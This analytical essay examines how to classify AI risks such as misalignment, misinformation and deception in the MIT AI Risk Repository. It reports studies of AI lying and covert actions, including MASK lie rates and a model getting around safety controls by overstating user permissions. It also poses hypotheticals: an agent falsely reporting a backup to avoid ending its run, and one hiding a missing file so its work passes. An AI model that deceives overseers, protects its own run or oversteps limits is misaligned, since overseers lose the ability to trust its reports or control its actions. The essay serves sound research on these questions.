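Slattery and colleagues trace the opacity covered by subdomain 7.4 to the complexity of the models, the volume of training data and companies' reluctance to share details. None of these causes involves the AI hiding anything. Opacity can conceal a bug, a bias or a wrong goal, but a system with no fault can be just as opaque.

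Hiding its aims from its overseers is something a system does, and Slattery and colleagues describe it under 7.1. Suppose a hospital's model recommends the wrong drug. If the complaint is that doctors can't find out why, the case belongs in 7.4. If the model fails on scans from a new machine, the case belongs in 7.3. If the model has learned to invent a rationale because reviewers approve recommendations that have one, 7.1 is the better choice.

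Subdomain 7.4 should cover only cases where the lack of an explanation is itself the problem, for instance because an auditor can't check a system or a patient can't challenge a decision. If it covered every failure that nobody can explain, most failures of large models would qualify, and the category would reflect how well researchers understand models more than the risks the models pose.

Opacity also makes the choice between 7.1 and 7.3 hard to verify, because it leaves only the system's behaviour as evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agent on a simple game and still needed extra experiments to tell whether it was heading right or heading for the wall. They also found that the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies for the coin. It isn't obvious which proxy should count as the agent's goal.

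Someone coding a news story can't build new levels to find out. A coder who follows the repository's rule against inferring intent will usually choose 7.3 when the story describes a failure but no goal. That is a fair default for a single story, but over hundreds it shifts the totals towards 7.3.

### How well coders agree

Slattery and colleagues call for a validation study with coders from outside their team, but they have not yet run one. The closest work so far comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker. It uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, into the repository's categories. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports on an incident and assigns a domain, a subdomain and causal codes, briefly justifying each choice. In response to a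 second request, it rates the severity of the harm. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, but Mylius gives no such figure for subdomains.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of the tracker that compared eight language models' classifications of ten incidents with labels agreed on by two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research. The reviewers first classified the incidents independently, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the models, and then resolved their differences.

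When classifying incidents by subdomain, the models that fell short of the human benchmark missed it by about ten percentage points, a difference of one incident. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall. Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time, averaged over all the schemes in the study, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. Agreement among the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

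The Initiative concludes that the models are about as accurate as the human baseline. The evidence for this is thin. Ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, and the two scores measure different things. The human baseline is how often the reviewers agreed with each other before their discussion, while the models' score is how often they matched the labels agreed on afterwards. Suppose the reviewers disagreed on four incidents and each changed their label on two. They would have matched each other on six out of ten, but each would have matched the agreed labels on eight. A model that matched seven would beat the baseline of six but do worse than either reviewer.

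For the boundary between 7.1 and 7.3, the pilot shows almost nothing. Only two of its ten incidents came from domain 7.

### Why nearly every incident lands in 7.3

The AI Incident Database publishes the automatic classifications for 988 incidents. Of these, 261 are in domain 7, and 253 of the 261 are in 7.3, which leaves eight for 7.1 and the other subdomains combined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, which charts incidents from 2015 to 2025, also puts the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 in 7.3. The tracker has now classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so the 988 are about three-fifths of its current total.

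The two subdomains are nearly the same size among the published risks in the repository, but subdomain 7.3 is at least 31 times as large among these incidents.

In the incident figures, nearly all reports of an AI system going wrong appear to describe a failure to perform. Almost all domain 7 incidents fall under subdomain 7.3, so a chart of them is not a suitable measure of misalignment.

The figures can't show that misalignment is rare, because reporting is voluntary and press reports seldom contain evidence of what goal a system was pursuing. In the Hugging Face case, that evidence came from OpenAI's internal records. The figures also don't show that 7.3 contains many unrecognised cases of misalignment, and many of its incidents may be the malfunctions they appear to be.

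The count for 7.1 is also sensitive to small classification errors. If 5% of the incidents in 7.3 belonged in 7.1, moving them would add about 13 incidents to 7.1 and more than double its count. The Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so a jump in 7.1 after that could come entirely from the change of classifier.

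## Where to file deception by an AI

The repository has no subdomain for deception. Slattery and colleagues mention it, or content that deceives, under five different ones:

- In 7.1, deception is a means. A misaligned system misleads people about its behaviour and goals so that it can keep pursuing them.
- In 7.2, it is an ability, alongside persuasion and cyber-offence.
- In 3.1, "deceptive information" is something a system puts out inadvertently.
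- In 4.1, deceiving the public is the purpose of whoever runs a disinformation campaign.
- In 4.3, deceiving a particular victim is the purpose of a fraudster or a cheat.

An entry that reads only "AI may deceive people" could go in any of these subdomains, so the count for one of them doesn't measure how much concern about deceptive AI there is in the literature.

### What counts as inadvertent

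The hardest boundary is between 3.1 and 7.1, partly because Slattery and colleagues kept in 3.1 the distinction that Weidinger and colleagues had drawn between misinformation and malicious use. That distinction depends on what the user intended and leaves open whether a model could have an aim of its own.

A falsehood that serves the AI's own aim therefore does not clearly belong on either side. Only the word "inadvertently" in the short definition keeps it out of 3.1.

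The coders mostly followed that wording. The AI misinforms people unintentionally in 55% of the entries in 3.1, its intent is unclear in 28%, and it misinforms them on purpose in 4%. Since 3.1 has only about 45 entries, the 4% is about two entries, which could easily be coding errors.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, is a bigger problem for the definition. The supplement lists training that encourages it among the common sources of misinformation, along with noisy data, outdated knowledge and randomness in how models pick words. The other three are ordinary sources of error, but a sycophantic model may have the right answer and give a more welcome one because people rated welcome answers highly during training. That looks like reward hacking, which the definition of 7.1 mentions. Whether the result is "inadvertent" depends on whose intention counts, since the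 developers didn't intend the flattery but it isn't random either.

Slattery and colleagues cite only one document for this cause, a 2024 survey of language-model risks by Cui and colleagues. The coders placed risks from that survey in subdomain 3.1 and none in 7.1.

### Three places to put a lie

Suppose an agent skips a database backup but tells its supervisor that it made one, because admitting the truth would end its run. The case for filing this under 7.1 is that the falsehood serves the agent's aim. Better data or a fact-checking tool, the usual remedies for misinformation, would not help because the agent already has the facts. Unless its developers change its aim, it will make false reports about other things too.

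Some evidence suggests that training can supply this remedy. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, in 26 evaluations. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time on average. After the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. Part of the fall may have occurred because models often noticed that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. The lower rate also does not prove that the model's aims changed.

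An AI system's aim could presumably be a reason to file its deception outside domain 3, which covers information harms, because a human's purpose already is. People taken in by propaganda or a scam hold false beliefs, but the repository puts those cases in domain 4 because of what somebody was trying to do. The argument for filing AI deception in domain 3 is that the harm to the victim doesn't depend on intent. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is equally ill whether the chatbot was mistaken, flattering or scheming. Slattery and colleagues intended the Domain Taxonomy to sort risks by their effects, and the effect here is a false belief. Intent is also hard to establish, and the coders were not supposed to infer it. This is a good argument about how to treat victims, but as a filing rule it would also put propaganda and scams in domain 3.

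Subdomain 7.2 is attractive because an evaluator can measure an ability before anyone uses it, so a developer can act before release. The evaluator instructs a model to mislead a test audience and counts how many people it fools, without having to settle what the model's goals are. But much the same ability lets a model explain a difficult idea or write a convincing villain, since all of these require predicting what a reader will believe. It is therefore unsurprising that a strong model can deceive, and this gives little indication of whether it will.

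Under the earlier test of ability, use and direction, warnings about an AI's skill at deception fit 7.2, and falsehoods that a person asked for fit domain 4. A falsehood that nobody asked for belongs in 7.1 if it helped the system towards some outcome and in 3.1 if it was merely wrong.

### Whether the model has to mean it

That rule assumes that a system has an aim, which some researchers would dispute. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), a survey of examples, avoids most of this difficulty by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to reach some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires a pattern of falsehoods occurring where they help produce a certain result, but not human-like beliefs or intentions. Sycophancy fits the definition, and the survey includes it.

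Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating all three mistakes. A coder who writes that a chatbot "lied to keep the user happy" implies intent and so places the case in 7.1, but a model that was only imitating flattering prose in its training data could have given the same answer.

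One reply is that a coder using Park and colleagues' definition makes a claim only about a pattern of behaviour, not about an inner life. This reply works, but the definition makes the category very broad. It could include a model trained to be brief that regularly drops caveats and leaves readers with false beliefs, though few people would call that deception.

A better reply is that the criticism concerns the quality of the evidence, which researchers can improve. A single transcript of a chatbot saying something false and convenient should stay in 3.1. The case for 7.1 is much stronger if, over many trials, the same chatbot gives the true answer whenever the falsehood would gain it nothing.

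### Whether honesty and accuracy come apart

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts what the model believes and the model means the listener to accept it. "Belief" here means the answer that a model gives consistently when it is under no pressure. A model that sincerely repeats an error is inaccurate but honest.

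Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers put the model in a situation where telling the truth conflicts with its task. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief about the fact and so can't have lied.

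Here are some of the results from early 2025:

| Model | Items on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). In *The MASK Benchmark*, a post announcing the work, the researchers write that other ways of scoring honesty weakened the second correlation, so they are confident only that honesty did not improve with scale. Even this weaker finding shows that a more knowledgeable model isn't automatically more honest.

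The measurement has weaknesses. On 150 items that Ren and colleagues checked by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time. They also built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it, so a critic could object that the models were playing a part. They tried to exclude obvious role play, and when they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This makes it unlikely that the models had lost track of the facts, but it is weaker evidence that they meant to deceive.

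Newer models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the improvement since 2025 depends on the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying on 73.4% of items, but no model that Ren and colleagues tested was openly honest on more than 46%, because models often dodged the question.

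Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Yet on factual questions without access to sources, its net score is about the same as its predecessor's and higher than every other Claude model's. A model can therefore still be less honest than others without being less accurate, which supports keeping subdomains 3.1 and 7.1 separate.

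Not every lie on such a test belongs in 7.1. Mythos 5.1 scored worse mainly because it followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. Some MASK scenarios include explicit requests for disinformation. Under the repository's definitions, propaganda that a model writes at a person's request belongs in 4.1, however dishonest the model was in writing it. A "lie rate" measures how willing a model is to say what it doesn't believe, and much of that willingness comes from following instructions.

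### How the EU and IBM divide it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, separates deception by what it puts at risk. It lists deception as a possible cause of "loss of control", in which people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists deception as one method of "harmful manipulation", the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A model that misleads its overseers therefore raises a loss-of-control risk, while one that helps to mislead an electorate raises a manipulation risk.

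This division is cleaner than the repository's, because a coder can usually identify the victim without deciding what the model's goal was. The code's headings match the repository's subdomains only roughly. Most loss-of-control entries would go to 7.1 and most manipulation entries to 4.1, but those about a model's growing ability to persuade fit 7.2. Because the code deals with very large-scale risks, an invented citation or a single phone scam would fall outside both headings.

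IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, part of the company's atlas of AI risks, lists deceptive tactics among the ways an AI agent can act against human values or policies. This is close to 7.1, but IBM describes the agent as developing a "capacity for scheming" from instructions given in a particular context, so the risk also involves the agent's ability and perhaps human direction. The same list includes people using agents for unintended purposes.

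Slattery and colleagues include a 2025 IBM document in the repository. The coders placed some of the document's risks in 3.1, 4.1 and 4.3, but none in 7.1 or 7.2. They may have worked from a version without the deception entry. Anyone converting an IBM-based risk register should code that entry from scratch.

### Four cases

The codes in the middle column assume that the coder knows only the facts on the left.

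| Case | Code | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a lawyer a court case that doesn't exist | 3.1 | 7.1 if it searched, found nothing and made up a case so that its answer would look complete; 4.3 if the lawyer wanted a fake to win with |
| A chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken claim | 3.1 | 7.1 if it reliably gives the right answer to people who haven't revealed an opinion; 5.1 if the company wanted flattery in order to keep users attached |
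| A scammer clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents | 4.3 | 4.1 if the voice is a politician's and the aim is to sway voters; 7.1 if an agent whose honest user told it only to raise money thought of the call itself |
| An agent hands in its work without mentioning a missing file that blocked part of it | 3.1, provisionally | 7.3 if it never registered that the file was missing; 7.1 if it did and kept quiet so that the work would pass |

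The invented citation could also go in 7.3, as a failure of reliability, but subdomain 3.1 is more specific because the harm comes from the lawyer believing it. A model can know a lot and still guess when it should admit ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first among the models in one test of factual recall but only 15th on a measure of whether models admit ignorance when they would otherwise answer wrongly. Guessing too readily is overconfidence, which is different from saying something the model believes to be false, so this result alone is no reason to move the case to 7.1.

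The sycophantic answer goes under 3.1, where the supplement names sycophancy. The comparison that would justify 7.1 can mislead, because a model that changes its answer when a doctor mentions a new guideline may simply be taking the doctor's word for it. Ren and colleagues kept prompts that cite new evidence out of their benchmark for this reason. Models also differ in how often they give way. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

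Slattery and colleagues describe voice cloning in two subdomains. Under 4.1 they mention phishing messages in the cloned voice of a loved one, and under 4.3 they mention scammers who impersonate a trusted contact to ask for money. Purpose is a better guide to filing these cases than scale, which the subdomain titles suggest using. A gang that calls ten thousand families is still after money, and a forged recording sent to a single newspaper may be meant to swing an election.

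The missing file is harder to code because the agent's report may contain no false statement. MASK would not catch such an omission. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers acknowledges that the benchmark scores lies of omission as evasion, even though they manipulate what the user believes.

The omission wouldn't belong in 7.1 just because a developer called it misaligned, since developers can use the word more broadly than the repository does. Anthropic, for example, counts both deception and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, but the repository would put the misuse in domain 4. It also wouldn't settle the matter if the agent began to mention obstacles once its instructions told it to list them, because that instruction could help whether the agent had been forgetful or evasive.

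A record of the agent noticing the file and deciding to leave it out would settle the question. The aim behind such a decision needn't be sinister. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model did so to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Those cases still belong in 7.1 because the model misrepresented its permissions to get past limits that people had set.

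Rates of this behaviour can change quickly between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of an earlier Anthropic system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anyone classifying either result under 7.1 would first want to know how Anthropic distinguished dishonest summaries from careless ones.

### Would two codes solve the problem?

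A second code would preserve some information that a single code loses. If the coder could record the agent's false backup report as both 7.1, for its source, and 3.1, for its effect, readers interested in either misalignment or misinformation would find it. The coder could also give the cloned voice both 4.3 and 7.2 if the report on it also warned about how little audio the software needs.

Subdomain 3.1 covers only inadvertent falsehoods, so it contradicts 7.1 when both are applied to the same statement. Double coding would require Slattery and colleagues to drop "inadvertently" from 3.1 and define it by the false belief alone. Even then, a double code could mean either that both descriptions are true or that the coder couldn't decide between them. Totals would also depend on how freely each coder added a second label.

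The existing causal codes help a little, because an entry in 3.1 stands out if its cause is coded as an intentional AI. A separate field for whom the falsehood served would be more useful, with the options of the system, its developer, its user, nobody and unknown. Coders would probably choose "unknown" most often for incidents in the news, but the field would at least make any guess about motive explicit instead of leaving it implicit in the choice of subdomain.
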